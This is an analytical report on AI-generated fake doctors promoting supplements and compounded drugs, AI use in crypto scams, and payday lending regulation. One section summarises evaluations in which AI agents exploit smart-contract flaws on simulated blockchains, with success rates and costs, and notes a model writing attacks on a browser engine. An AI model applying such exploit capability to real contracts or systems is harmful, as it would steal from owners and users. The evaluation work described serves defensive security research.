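Since 1996, Spain's Royal Decree 1907/1996 has forbidden advertisers to use testimonials from health professionals, celebrities or supposed patients to encourage people to buy health products. Someone who publicly claims to be a doctor without the qualification may also be committing a crime. Even so, Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) found that 25 of the 250 profiles posed as health professionals and that their videos had 397 million views. Of the 25, 64% sold products, mostly food supplements. Three displayed the blue badge that is supposed to mean Meta has verified the account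 holder's identity.

This case shows that a national ban is hard to enforce against a seller abroad unless the platform helps. European Union law already obliges Instagram to reduce the risk of illegal content spreading. After the investigation appeared, Meta said it had taken action against some of the accounts. The case doesn't show that the Spanish ban has failed, because more than half of the 250 profiles were based in the United States, 61% posted in English, and nobody knows how many of the views came from Spain. A fair test would compare what Spanish and American users see.

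### The Rosabella case

Rosabella, an American brand that sells beetroot and moringa products, is the best-documented case of a supplement brand whose promoters relied on AI. One promoter was Harry Chang, the New Zealander behind the TikTok video with 1.3 million views. According to 404 Media, Chang created a woman in a surgical mask with Google's Veo 3 and a second woman, speaking on a stage, with HeyGen. He got the speaker's voice from ElevenLabs and joined the pieces in CapCut, a video editor. He had also changed the borrowed script to make the product seem like an old remedy from Asia or Africa.

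Creators like Chang earn a commission when a viewer buys through the TikTok Shop link on their video. Chang claimed in one video title that he made $67,420 from a single AI video, and in another that his profit was $51,000 a month. Luca Washenko, Rosabella's founder, said in a recruitment video that the brand had paid creators more than $400,000 in the previous month and that some individuals had made over $300,000. These figures are hard to trust, because Washenko was recruiting and Chang was teaching the method to an online audience. Still, the brand evidently valued Chang's work, since Washenko gave him a Rolex on stage.

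Humann, which sells a rival beetroot product, sued Rosabella's owner, Ambrosia Brands, in February 2026. It alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced hundreds of TikTok videos and coached creators in a private Discord channel. It also alleges that nearly all the "doctors" in the videos are AI-generated and that their health claims are unfounded. Ambrosia responds that Humann offers no facts to show that Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to the videos. That defence concerns who is responsible for the videos and would apply whether or not the doctors exist.

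No court finding supports either side so far. 404 Media could verify for itself only that the videos exist, that many were still online, and that a company of Washenko's had advertised for an editor to make ten AI videos a day from preset scripts. The advertisement casts some doubt on Rosabella's earlier statement to 404 Media that it didn't use AI-generated accounts to promote its products. But it specified "compliant" content, and it doesn't prove that anyone at the company ordered false medical claims.

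Lawsuits between competitors are an unreliable substitute for a regulator. SDNY Blog reports that in July 2026 a New York judge dismissed a false-advertising suit by the drug maker Novo Nordisk against Zealthy, a seller of compounded weight-loss drugs, because Zealthy's statements could be read as accurate. An invented doctor would be harder to defend as accurate, but Humann still has to link that doctor to Ambrosia.

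The Salmonella recall is separate from the lawsuit, which concerns beetroot products. In February 2026 American health agencies linked Rosabella's moringa capsules to an outbreak of drug-resistant Salmonella that put several people in hospital. The capsules would have been contaminated even if they had been advertised truthfully. The link to the outbreak is a finding by public authorities, whereas the lawsuit consists of allegations.

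AI may have led more people to take the supplements. The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements*, a reprint of a New York Times article from March 2026, describes AI avatars on TikTok promoting Rosabella's moringa, some of them unlabelled. Nobody has estimated how many sales the avatars produced. Recording the outbreak as an AI harm in an incident database would be a loose use of the term.

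Rosabella is also the case behind Mallory DeMille's argument that marketers chose supplements because oversight was weak. She told 404 Media that these marketers were former dropshippers, people who sell goods online without holding the stock. She said that human influencers had already made unfounded health claims with few consequences, and that the AI videos copy those claims. Washenko's record partly fits her account, since he sold caffeine vapes on TikTok before Rosabella. DeMille describes the self-selection that the concentration claim predicts, but she is inferring the marketers' motives as an observer, and Chang himself pointed to demand.

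### Imitated professors

In August 2025, a colleague told David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health at the University of Liverpool, that he was appearing on TikTok. Someone had altered footage of a conference talk so that Taylor-Robinson, who isn't an expert on menopause, seemed to discuss "thermometer leg", a supposed menopause symptom, and recommend a probiotic from Wellness Nest, an American supplement company.

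TikTok told his university that the video broke no rules. When he and his children reported it, TikTok decided that the posts did break its rules, but only limited their visibility. It banned the account after Full Fact contacted it on 24 September, by which time the video had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderation error.

Full Fact then found eight videos of Duncan Selbie, a former head of Public Health England, elsewhere on the account. A search for links to Wellness Nest's website also turned up apparent deepfakes on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube.

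Wellness Nest said the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. The company does pay affiliates for sales, and some of the accounts' links contained what looked like referral codes, but Full Fact couldn't establish whether the codes belonged to the company's programme or had earned anybody money. Wellness Nest also said it was a small team and couldn't monitor affiliates around the world. It didn't answer when Full Fact asked whether it had ever dropped an affiliate for posting deepfakes, or whether it knew of a blog that explained how to earn money from the company by making them.

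That leaves open whether the company encouraged the deepfakes, tolerated them or didn't know about them. Under a commission scheme, it can collect its share of a sale made with a deepfake it didn't ask for.

### Finding cases and counting them

In July 2026 the New York Times published a video investigation based on hundreds of AI-generated advertisements for supplements. The advertisements typically showed avatars resembling doctors or practitioners of Eastern medicine, with fake credentials, fake offices and many American flags, according to *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation* (McEvoy, 2026). One claimed that a herbal product had treated kidney disease better than medication. The Times didn't give an exact count of the advertisements or explain how it found them.

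A Chinese agency with 40 employees told the Times that it makes about 1,200 AI videos a day at roughly $10 each, according to the narration that Kaur reproduces in *Your Wife Won't Recognise You*. The agency's clients sell toys and electronics as well as supplements. This is slight evidence against the idea that synthetic salespeople are used especially to sell weakly regulated products, although a fake customer who praises a toy does less damage than a fake doctor who discourages someone from taking insulin.

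The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade body for supplement makers, replied that fake experts and illegal disease claims are "clear violations of the law" and that AI had only made old tactics easier. The tactics do predate today's video tools. Media Matters reported on accounts selling weight-loss supplements with doctored material in 2021. The council also supports a mandatory product list and stronger enforcement, as do the industry's main critics.

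Other investigations have found larger numbers. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified 232 Facebook accounts with a combined 81.5 million followers; 37 of the accounts posed as doctors. Silverman's *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was* (2026) reports on Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company whose network sells diet apps, devices and supplements. His outlet, Indicator, and six partner newsrooms analysed more than 30,000 Meta advertisements and found over 70 invented doctors and health experts, though they didn't show that AI had produced all of them. Meta displayed the sampled advertisements more than 400 million times in the European Union in a year.

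| Investigation | How it found cases | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | Followed up one professor's complaint, then searched for links to one company | Deepfakes of academics and doctors on several platforms |
| Science Feedback | Searched TikTok for "doctor advice", then followed its suggestions | 18 accounts in a few hours |
| Maldita.es, Instagram | Collected profiles from its feed, then searched their followers | 250 AI health profiles, 25 posing as health professionals |
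| New York Times | Did not explain | Hundreds of supplement advertisements |
| Silverman | Analysed advertisements and websites linked to one company | Over 70 invented doctors and experts |

These investigations looked for examples and didn't compare them with a total, such as all supplement advertisements on a platform in a given month, so they don't measure prevalence. Their methods also lead from one suspicious account to others like it. A search for "doctor advice" will find supposed doctors, and nobody seems to have looked as hard for invented mortgage brokers. The investigations show that the practice is widespread and cheap and reaches large audiences, but not that it is more common in supplements than in other industries.

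### Medvi, where more rules applied

Medvi is a telehealth company that sells compounded weight-loss drugs, which pharmacies mix. The FDA doesn't approve compounded drugs, but far more rules apply to them than to beetroot powder. A clinician has to prescribe them, and federal law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs except in cases such as a shortage. If weak product rules were the main reason for invented doctors, Medvi should have had fewer of these doctors than supplement sellers did.

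For *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, Buntz (2026) searched Meta's advertisement library for "MEDVi" in April 2026 and found more than 5,000 active results. Many of the advertisements ran under the names of apparently fabricated physicians, including "Professor Albust Dongledore". Another, "Dr. Robert Whitworth", advertised an erectile dysfunction product from a page that Facebook categorised as an entertainment website. The 5,000 figure includes every advertisement that matched the search, and Buntz didn't count how many featured a fake doctor.

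The FDA had sent Medvi a warning letter on 20 February 2026, but it concerned the company's claims about the drugs rather than the fake doctors. The FDA objected to wording that made Medvi look like the drugs' maker, and to phrases such as "same active ingredient" as Ozempic, which the agency said falsely implied FDA approval. Medvi was one of many recipients. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading online claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026) counts more than 40 such letters in late 2025 and 25 more in June 2026. So this sector had an active regulator, but it was checking websites for claims about the drugs while the fake doctors appeared on Facebook.

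Medvi says that it never received a letter from the FDA and that the website belonged to an affiliate marketing agency. Buntz notes that the letter is addressed to Medvi itself, in Delaware. Medvi's founder, Matthew Gallagher, told Business Insider that affiliates placed "maybe 30%" of the company's advertising. He said that company policy was to disclose actors and AI portrayals of doctors or not to use them, and that Medvi works to take down advertisements that break the policy. After Business Insider raised the matter with him, the number of active advertisements fell to about 2,800. The company also told Mediaweek that it had updated its marketing practices.

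Medvi only slightly weakens the claim that harmful uses of AI gather where regulation is weakest. Compounded drugs are loosely supervised, though the wider industry is strictly regulated, and many sellers had entered that market during a shortage of the approved versions. The case is better evidence for one of the rival explanations, that harmful uses gather where marketers earn commissions. Ambrosia, Wellness Nest and Medvi sell different products under different rules, but all three attributed the AI-generated endorsers to outside marketers when journalists or litigants confronted them.

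### New York's disclosure law

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required anyone who produces an advertisement containing a "synthetic performer" to disclose this conspicuously. Huamani (2026), in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, reports that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the law's biggest supporter, while advertising trade groups opposed it, saying it would create uncertainty. The law exempts audio advertisements and advertisements for films or games that themselves use synthetic performers.

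The law's definition of a synthetic performer leaves out some of the worst cases. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026), it includes only performers that viewers can't recognise as any identifiable person. The law therefore covers Felipe the cardiologist but not the fake version of Professor Taylor-Robinson, whose likeness other laws would have to protect.

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If Chang really earned $67,420 from one video, even the higher fine would have been about 7% of that. Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* notes that the law applies only to people who actually know about the synthetic performer, and that it doesn't define what counts as one violation. An agency making 1,200 unlabelled advertisements a day, at a total cost of $12,000, could owe about $6 million for that day if each video counted separately,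 but only $1,000 if the whole campaign counted as one violation.

The state's attorney general enforces the law. According to ArentFox Schiff, private parties can't sue under it, and the state has issued no guidance on compliance. No enforcement case appears to have become public in the law's first six months. It is too early to call the law a failure, but a marketer in Shanghai or New Zealand has little reason so far to worry about it.

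An AI label may not help viewers much. One video in the Maldita.es collection shows an avatar pouring coconut oil and hydrogen peroxide into an ear. It carried Meta's AI label and the words "synthetic performer-ad", but still drew 6.5 million views and comments such as "thank you, doctor". Some of those comments may be fake. Even so, the label shows only that the person is synthetic, and viewers still have to work out for themselves that the remedy is nonsense.

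### Supplement law or the platforms?

Even a perfect supplement law wouldn't cover many of the invented doctors. Kilo's network used them to sell diet apps, and Medvi's marketers used them to sell prescription drugs. Most of the 18 TikTok accounts that Science Feedback found weren't openly selling anything. The people running them may have wanted to earn TikTok's payments to creators, which require 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in a month, or to sell the accounts later.

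The platforms already prohibit most of this, so the problem is enforcement. TikTok bans misleading impersonation and requires labels on AI-generated content, and Meta forbids advertisements that promise to cure incurable diseases. The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Reset Tech found more than 350,000 Facebook advertisements for 390 unregulated health supplements and called Meta's enforcement "inconsistent, retroactive and delayed". Meta said it had removed the advertisements. TikTok says that, of the rule-breaking content it removed in one quarter of 2025, it removed 99.3% before anyone reported it, but that percentage leaves out the videos it missed.

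Platforms also make money from the advertisements they fail to stop. Buntz cites a Reuters report that Meta projected a tenth of its 2024 revenue would come from advertising for scams and banned goods.

Supplement law still matters because it determines how easily marketers can find something to sell and how much they lose when a platform bans them. More than three quarters of the 250 Instagram profiles were less than seven months old, so accounts are evidently easy to replace. A brand that needed a licence would be harder to replace. Product rules are also the only protection against contaminated capsules, since an advertising policy could not have prevented the Salmonella contamination of Rosabella's moringa.

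Fake doctors seem to benefit more from weak policing by the platforms than from weak regulation by the FDA. The platforms can see the video, the account and often the payment, whereas the FDA may not know that the product exists. This is a problem for the claim that harmful uses gather where regulation is weakest, because banks, drug companies and toy makers all advertise on the same platforms. If weak policing by the platforms were the only cause, invented experts should appear wherever they help sell a product, and thin supplement rules would explain only any excess in supplements. Measuring that excess would require counting the invented doctors in a random sample of advertisements for supplements, compounded drugs and approved drugs on one platform. This would be easier in Europe, where Meta publishes figures on how often it shows each advertisement. Silverman notes that Meta offers nothing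 comparable for the United States.

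## Crypto: AI in scams and attacks on automated contracts

Crypto fraud is easier to measure than supplement fraud because crypto payments usually leave a public record on a blockchain. This shared ledger lists every transfer between addresses, mostly without the owners' names. Tracing companies work out which addresses belong to scammers and add up the money those addresses receive. They can sometimes see a scammer paying for AI tools. Because these companies sell their tracing to governments and businesses, they benefit when crypto crime looks large, so their figures need checking against other sources.

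### Why fraudsters like crypto

Crypto appeals to scammers and lawful users alike because payments cross borders and arrive almost at once, as *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) explains. Burns Koven, who leads cyber threat intelligence at the tracing firm Chainalysis, was testifying to a Senate committee about scams that target older people.

Crypto payments are also hard to reverse, whereas banks can sometimes recover money sent to a scammer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a city government in Oregon that wired more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. A bank had already frozen that account because of an earlier fraud, and the city's own bank recalled the money.

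Crypto has a partial equivalent in stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze coins, but somebody has to spot the fraud before the scammer swaps them for something else. Stablecoins carried 84% of the verified fraud payments in *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*, from TRM Labs, another tracing firm.

Crypto licensing is uneven. In the European Union, exchanges and firms that hold customers' coins need a licence under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, and a licence from one member state is valid in all of them. Existing firms had until 1 July 2026 at the latest to get one. American exchanges have traditionally registered with the Treasury and obtained licences state by state. The GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect no later than January 2027, adds federal rules for stablecoin issuers, including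 a requirement that they be able to freeze coins when the law requires it. Congress has also debated a wider law on crypto trading. In the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets*, critics of gaps in the bill cite drug cartel members who laundered fentanyl money through crypto.

These rules bind exchanges and issuers, but scammers usually operate elsewhere. Burns Koven said scammers launder most of their takings through overseas firms, and credited American money-laundering rules for this. That fits regulatory arbitrage, though it doesn't help the customers who lost the money. Enforcement has also displaced some activity. Huione, a Cambodian group, ran a Telegram marketplace where scammers could buy tools and launder money. The US Treasury cut it off from the American financial system and Telegram removed some of its accounts,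 but the vendors moved to other platforms and continued largely as before.

### Do scams that buy AI make more money?

Chainalysis traced at least $14 billion that scammers received worldwide in 2025, and expects the total to pass $17 billion as it identifies more addresses. It then looked for scams that had sent crypto to known AI vendors, often Chinese sellers on Telegram who offer face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

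According to Burns Koven, scams with such payments took an average of $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for scams without them. Their median daily revenue was $4,838 versus $518, and they received about 35 transfers a day versus about four. Burns Koven reads this as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive.

That may be right, but the comparison can't show it, because larger operations may be more likely to buy AI. Other figures in the same testimony strongly suggest this. Scams that bought phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites and messages, were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams. Those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. A phishing kit is unlikely to multiply anyone's income by 688. Organised gangs are probably more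 likely than amateurs to buy kits, and the same pattern could easily account for a 4.5-fold gap between scams that paid AI vendors and scams that didn't.

A few very large operations probably pull up both averages. At the median daily revenue for its group, a scam with AI payments would need about 660 days to take the average of $3.2 million, and one without them would need nearly 1,400 days to take the average of $719,000.

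Another problem is that the group without recorded payments includes AI users. Burns Koven acknowledged that many scammers buy AI tools through traditional payment channels, which don't appear on the blockchain. If these scammers were otherwise typical, the comparison would understate how much AI helps a scam. But a beginner probably pays for a chatbot by card or uses a free one, while a scam compound orders face-swapping software from a specialist. In that case, the comparison is mostly between big operations and everyone else.

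Chainalysis could run a better test with data it already has. The ledger records the date of every payment, so the company could measure how each operation's income changed after its first purchase of AI, and compare that with the change over the same period at operations of similar size that hadn't bought any. This wouldn't be conclusive, because operations may buy AI when they are already growing, but it would control for the largest differences in size.

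TRM Labs, by contrast, reports that AI use in scams rose about fivefold in 2025 while the money sent to scam addresses fell from $38 billion to $35 billion. If AI made the typical scam several times more lucrative, the total should probably have risen. But it could still have fallen if AI use started from a very low base, or if scammers with AI took victims from scammers without it.

The 8% fall may also disappear, because the latest year's figure is always incomplete and tracing firms keep finding more illicit addresses. The revisions can be much larger than 8%. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the firm's estimate of all illicit crypto flows in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion after one year. The firm's figure for scams in 2024 was also revised up from $9.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*.

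TRM's index of AI adoption in crypto crime was 54 out of 100 in August 2026, up 40% in a year, according to The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026). Crowdfund Insider's *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged to Enable Crypto Crime* adds that the index was about 28 in 2024, and that TRM now calls AI use "mature" in scams but only "emerging" in hacking. In mid-2025, Redbord, of TRM, told Congress that most AI-enabled fraud was still in the emerging phase, with people directing the tools. The change since then is plausible, but the index measures adoption, not how much money AI helped to steal.

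### What victims tell the FBI

The FBI's figures, which come from victims' complaints rather than blockchain records, are the best official check on the tracing firms' figures. In 2025 the bureau received just over a million complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of those complaints, 181,565 involved crypto.

| Source | What it counts | Total for 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
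| Chainalysis | Crypto received by scammers it has identified | At least $14 billion | Up 17% |
| TRM Labs | Crypto sent to fraud schemes | About $35 billion | Down 8% |
| FBI | Losses in complaints that mention crypto | $11.4 billion | Up 22% |

According to Thomson Reuters, the FBI's figure differs from the tracing firms' because the FBI counts what victims report, while the firms count what they can prove on the blockchain. The firms also count worldwide, whereas complaints from outside the United States account for only about $1.6 billion of the FBI's total losses. Since the FBI's $11.4 billion comes mostly from American complaints, and many victims never report a scam, a worldwide total of $14 billion or even $17 billion looks low.

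The FBI's figure is also somewhat inflated. The FBI tags a complaint as crypto if it refers to virtual currency at all. The tag covers 84% of investment-fraud complaints, but ASIS International, an association of security professionals, puts the share with crypto losses at 72%. Some losses may also be counted twice. Victims of "recovery scams", who pay a fake law firm or official to get stolen crypto back, reported losing $1.4 billion, and the FBI warns that this can include their original losses.

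Chainalysis and TRM's scam estimates differ by more than a factor of two, but their totals for all illicit crypto in 2025 are close, at $154 billion and $158 billion respectively. So they probably disagree more about what counts as a scam, or which addresses belong to scammers, than about how much illicit money there is.

Some larger estimates add little new evidence. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) scales up the FBI's figures to allow for victims who never report. This turns $11.4 billion of crypto losses into $80.7 billion, and $893 million of AI-related losses into $6.3 billion. Both figures are multiplied by about seven, so the estimate can't show whether AI scams go unreported more or less often than other scams.

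### Testing AI agents on smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules, with no employee to approve each payment. A flaw in the program can let a stranger take the money. In November 2025 an attacker used such a flaw to steal more than $120 million from Balancer, a crypto trading application.

Smart contracts have very little oversight before launch. People put more than nine million of them on one blockchain between April and October 2025. Some developers pay for a security audit, but the blockchain doesn't require one. A licensed European exchange would score well on permission to enter, while an anonymous contract would score zero on most of the five elements of oversight.

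Researchers usually test AI agents, which are models that can use software tools over many steps, on a copy of a blockchain as it stood just before a known theft. The copy runs on an isolated computer, so no real money moves. Researchers give the agent a contract's code and see whether it can take the money in the copy.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues published the largest early test in December 2025, in a project backed by the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), published in February, used flaws that human auditors had found, mostly in public competitions. In March, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested five agents on real incidents. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues updated the December test in May in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), and included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users.

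| Study | Sample | Success | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 405 contracts that attackers had robbed in 2020–2025 | 207 (51%), across ten models | $550 million |
| Xiao and colleagues | 34 of these, robbed after the models' training data ended | 19 (56%), across three models | $4.6 million |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaw | Two new flaws | $3,694 |
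| OpenAI | 117 flaws from 40 audits | 71% for the best model on the attack task | Not given |
| *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* | 22 real incidents | None | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 contracts robbed after 1 January 2026 | All 12, by Mythos Preview | $35 million |

The $550 million figure is the least informative because accounts of the older thefts may have been in the models' training data, so part of the success could be recall. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, raised the same objection to OpenAI's test. The contracts from after the training cutoff give better evidence, but two of them accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. Dollar totals in such small samples depend heavily on how much money one or two contracts happened to hold.

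These tests also start with contracts that somebody has already robbed, which spares the agent most of the search. The test on 2,849 contracts is closer to what a thief would face. Running OpenAI's GPT-5 on all of them cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and exploiting the two flaws it found would have left a profit of $218. But costs have been falling fast. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by about 70%. Someone who repeated the search with a model as good as Mythos Preview would probably find more flaws.

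The zero in March is surprising. Older models had already succeeded on more than half of the post-cutoff contracts in Xiao and colleagues' test, so weak models can't be the whole explanation. Xiao and colleagues left out thefts that depended on stolen passwords or on tricking people, gave their agents specialised tools, and counted a success if any of eight attempts worked. In the March test, agents had six hours per incident and often got lost among the other programs that a contract depended on. The success rate therefore depends a lot on which incidents researchers choose and how they equip the agent.

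Other academic work gives some reassurance that the positive results are real. *V2E* (2026) rebuilt an earlier attack-testing system, A1, from its published description. The rebuilt version identified 22 of 36 past incidents, compared with 26 for the original. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has since assembled 541 real incidents from nine blockchains, which should make results less sensitive to a few contracts. It also tests whether agents can repair flaws. Defenders need this help because OpenAI found that its agents were better at attacking contracts than at finding every flaw or fixing them.

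### Simulated and real thefts

Four days after Xiao and colleagues' agent found one of the two new flaws, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. The researchers had found no way to contact that contract's developer. The other contract's developer didn't reply, but an anonymous volunteer rescued the money and returned it to its owners. It is unclear from their account whether the thief used AI.

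A theft looks the same on a public blockchain whether a person or an AI agent planned it. Xiao and colleagues presume that skilled people carried out the attacks of 2025, and estimate that AI agents could have carried out more than half of them without help. The Block reports TRM's finding that hackers increasingly use AI to analyse weaknesses and deceive staff, but using AI for part of an attack is very different from leaving the whole attack to an agent.

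Contract flaws also cause less of the damage than one might expect from the tests. Thieves took $2.87 billion in nearly 150 crypto hacks in 2025, according to TRM Labs, and more than half of that came from one exchange, Bybit. Most of the money was lost through stolen keys, compromised wallets and similar failures of access, not contract flaws. An AI agent skilled at reading contracts would have been little use in those thefts, though one skilled at deceiving employees might be.

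It is also unclear whether weak regulation exposes smart contracts to attack. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also wrote complete attacks for 21 of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages in Google's Chrome, a browser that banks and hospitals use too. Smart contracts differ mainly because their code is public and the money sits inside the program. Mandatory audits might catch some flaws before launch, but the tests don't compare audited contracts with unaudited ones.

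### Does the public ledger make crypto look worse?

Researchers can't easily repeat Chainalysis's comparison for scams paid by bank transfer, because bank records are private. Burns Koven told the senators that older ways of moving money don't offer the transparency of crypto. Xiao and colleagues similarly chose smart contracts because they could put a price on a flaw without guessing. Crypto therefore dominates the statistics on AI crime partly because crime involving crypto is easier to measure.

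Incident records can then misreport the numbers. The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, is based on Chainalysis's figures. Its computer-written summary attributes all $14 billion of crypto scam losses to impersonation scams that used AI, but Chainalysis's total covers every crypto scam it had traced, with or without AI.

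Complaints allow a fairer comparison, since a victim can report a bank transfer as easily as a crypto payment. The FBI gives two different counts of complaints that mention both AI and crypto, so the table shows ranges. The percentages and the last column are calculated from the FBI's figures.

| | Complaints that mention crypto | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 181,565 | 827,032 |
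| Number that also mention AI | 7,623–8,712 (4.2–4.8%) | 13,652–14,741 (1.7–1.8%) |
| Losses | $11.4 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Losses where the complaint mentions AI | $659–742 million (5.8–6.5%) | $152–235 million (1.6–2.5%) |

More than 60% of the AI complaints don't mention crypto, so AI scams that use other payment methods are more common. But crypto complaints account for roughly three quarters or more of the AI losses, and they are over twice as likely to mention AI. If AI had just followed existing fraud, the percentages should be about the same in both columns. This is some of the better evidence for the concentration claim, and it doesn't depend on the ledger.

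The FBI's AI tag covers any reference to AI, which is a serious weakness in this evidence. An investment scam that promises profits from an "AI trading program" counts even if the program doesn't exist, and crypto promoters often make such promises. Some of the difference may therefore come from what scammers advertise rather than the tools they use.

The mix of scam types also explains part of the gap in AI mentions between crypto and other complaints, but apparently not all of it. About 6% of investment-fraud complaints mention AI, compared with 0.4% of phishing complaints, and investment fraud makes up a third of crypto complaints but only about 1% of the rest. If investment-fraud complaints mention AI 6% of the time regardless of how the victim paid, they would account for nearly half of the AI mentions in crypto complaints. Among the remaining complaints, those involving crypto would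 still mention AI about twice as often as those without it (3.3–4.2% against 1.6–1.7%).

Victims of bank fraud may also be less likely to notice AI. In business email compromise, a scammer imitates an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. Victims reported $3 billion in losses from it in 2025, and only about 3% of that involved crypto. Complaints that mention AI account for 1% of the losses, but an employee who pays a fake invoice has little chance of knowing whether a chatbot wrote the email. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise that AI was involved.

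Federal Trade Commission data make crypto look less exceptional. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, bank payments account for the largest losses, followed by crypto, and credit cards are the most common payment method in fraud reports. These figures cover all scams, not only those involving AI. Crypto's losses are still large relative to its size, because it is a much smaller payment system than banking.

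None of these comparisons isolates the effect of oversight, because crypto payments differ from bank payments in speed, reversibility and the scams they are used for. Crypto kiosks, which turn cash into crypto, would allow a cleaner test. Victims reported losing $389 million through them in 2025, up 58% in a year, and people aged 60 or over lost about two thirds of it. Burns Koven wants more states to require transaction limits, warnings and refunds. If states adopt such rules at different times, researchers can compare states with and without them to see whether kiosk losses fall, whether complaints that mention AI also fall, and whether the same scammers switch to asking for bank transfers.

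## Payday lending: automated loans, prompts and debt collection

Each American state sets its own price limits on payday loans, which creates the kind of differences between states that a study of crypto kiosks would need. Nobody seems to have used these differences to study harmful AI. There is plenty of evidence that payday loans are expensive and that customers borrow repeatedly, but much less that AI makes the loans worse.

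### What the loans cost

A typical storefront payday loan costs $15 for every $100 borrowed and is due in 14 days. Multiplying 15% by 365/14 gives an annual percentage rate (APR) of about 391%. Someone who borrows $100 and repays it on time without renewing pays only $15, but someone who renews the loan all year would pay about $391 in fees.

Apps charge smaller fees on smaller amounts, which can produce even higher rates. Dave, a cash advance app, charges $5 or 5% of the advance, whichever is higher, according to *Payday Loan App Dave Files National Bank Application* (Rouzer, 2026). DailyPay offers advances through employers. Its most common advance was $20 for a week at a fee of $2.99, according to a New York lawsuit summarised in *Nickel and Dimed* (Burks, Farahi and colleagues, 2025).

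| Loan | Fee | Length | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 from a payday shop | $15 | 14 days | 391% |
| $50 from Dave | $5 | 7 days | 521% |
| $20 from DailyPay | $2.99 | 7 days | 780% |
| $100 under a 36% cap | $1.38 | 14 days | 36% |

A 36% annual cap effectively bans payday loans, because few lenders would make a two-week, $100 loan for $1.38 in interest. Congress set that cap for loans to military personnel, but there is no general federal limit. Burks and colleagues count 21 states, plus the District of Columbia, that have banned payday loans with triple-digit rates. The Arkansas constitution caps interest at 17%, while Utah allows triple-digit rates and doesn't limit the fees or tips that apps collect. Connecticut limits app charges to $4 per advance and $30 a month, including tips.

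Some states enforce their interest rate caps. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with the online lender Plain Green that cancels the interest on existing loans (*Attorney General Ellison stops online lender from charging Minnesotans nearly 700% interest*, 2026).

### Why some apps say they are not lenders

Earned wage access comes in two forms. Employer-based providers see how much a worker has earned so far and recover the advance through payroll. Direct-to-consumer apps such as Dave and EarnIn usually estimate earnings from the customer's bank account, then recover the advance from that account.

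Most providers of both kinds say they don't lend. They argue that the worker has already earned the money, that fees and tips are optional, and that the advance is "nonrecourse", meaning the company won't pursue a customer who fails to repay. Colorado is disputing the nonrecourse claim in court, according to *Colorado AG takes on EWA provider EarnIn* (Pizzolato, 2026). Law360's *Colo. AG Accuses EarnIn Of Making Illegal Payday Loans* reports that the state accuses EarnIn of charging rates of 1,000% or more.

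The optional fees are hard to avoid. *Picking Workers' Pockets* (Crotty and Saunders, 2026) cites federal data from eight employer-based providers showing that about 90% of workers paid at least one fee. It also cites California's regulator, which found that customers tipped on 73% of advances from companies that asked for tips. The free option often takes days to arrive, so it is little use to someone who needs money the same day.

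The argument that advances are earned wages rather than loans is stronger for employer-based products. Leach, Nesiba and Abdulhafiz, in *Earned Wage Access*, would treat these products as early pay if they stay within accrued wages and offer a free option, but would treat most direct-to-consumer advances as loans. They take this position even though a sponsor of their university's fintech programme is also MoneyLion's partner bank, which gives them some reason to favour apps like MoneyLion's.

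The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, drew a similar line in December 2025. In the CFPB's *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z); Non-application to Earned Wage Access Products* (2025), an advance is not credit under federal disclosure rules if it meets four conditions:

- Payroll data show that the worker has already earned the money.
- The provider recovers it through payroll, not from the worker's bank account.
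- The provider has no claim on the worker if the deduction falls short, and doesn't collect debts or report to credit bureaus.
- The provider doesn't assess the worker's credit risk.

The last condition means that a company using AI to predict repayment can't rely on this exemption. But the CFPB didn't say that products outside the exemption are credit. It also said that express fees and tips normally wouldn't count as finance charges even if the products were credit. That leaves a large regulatory gap for direct-to-consumer apps, at least in federal disclosure law.

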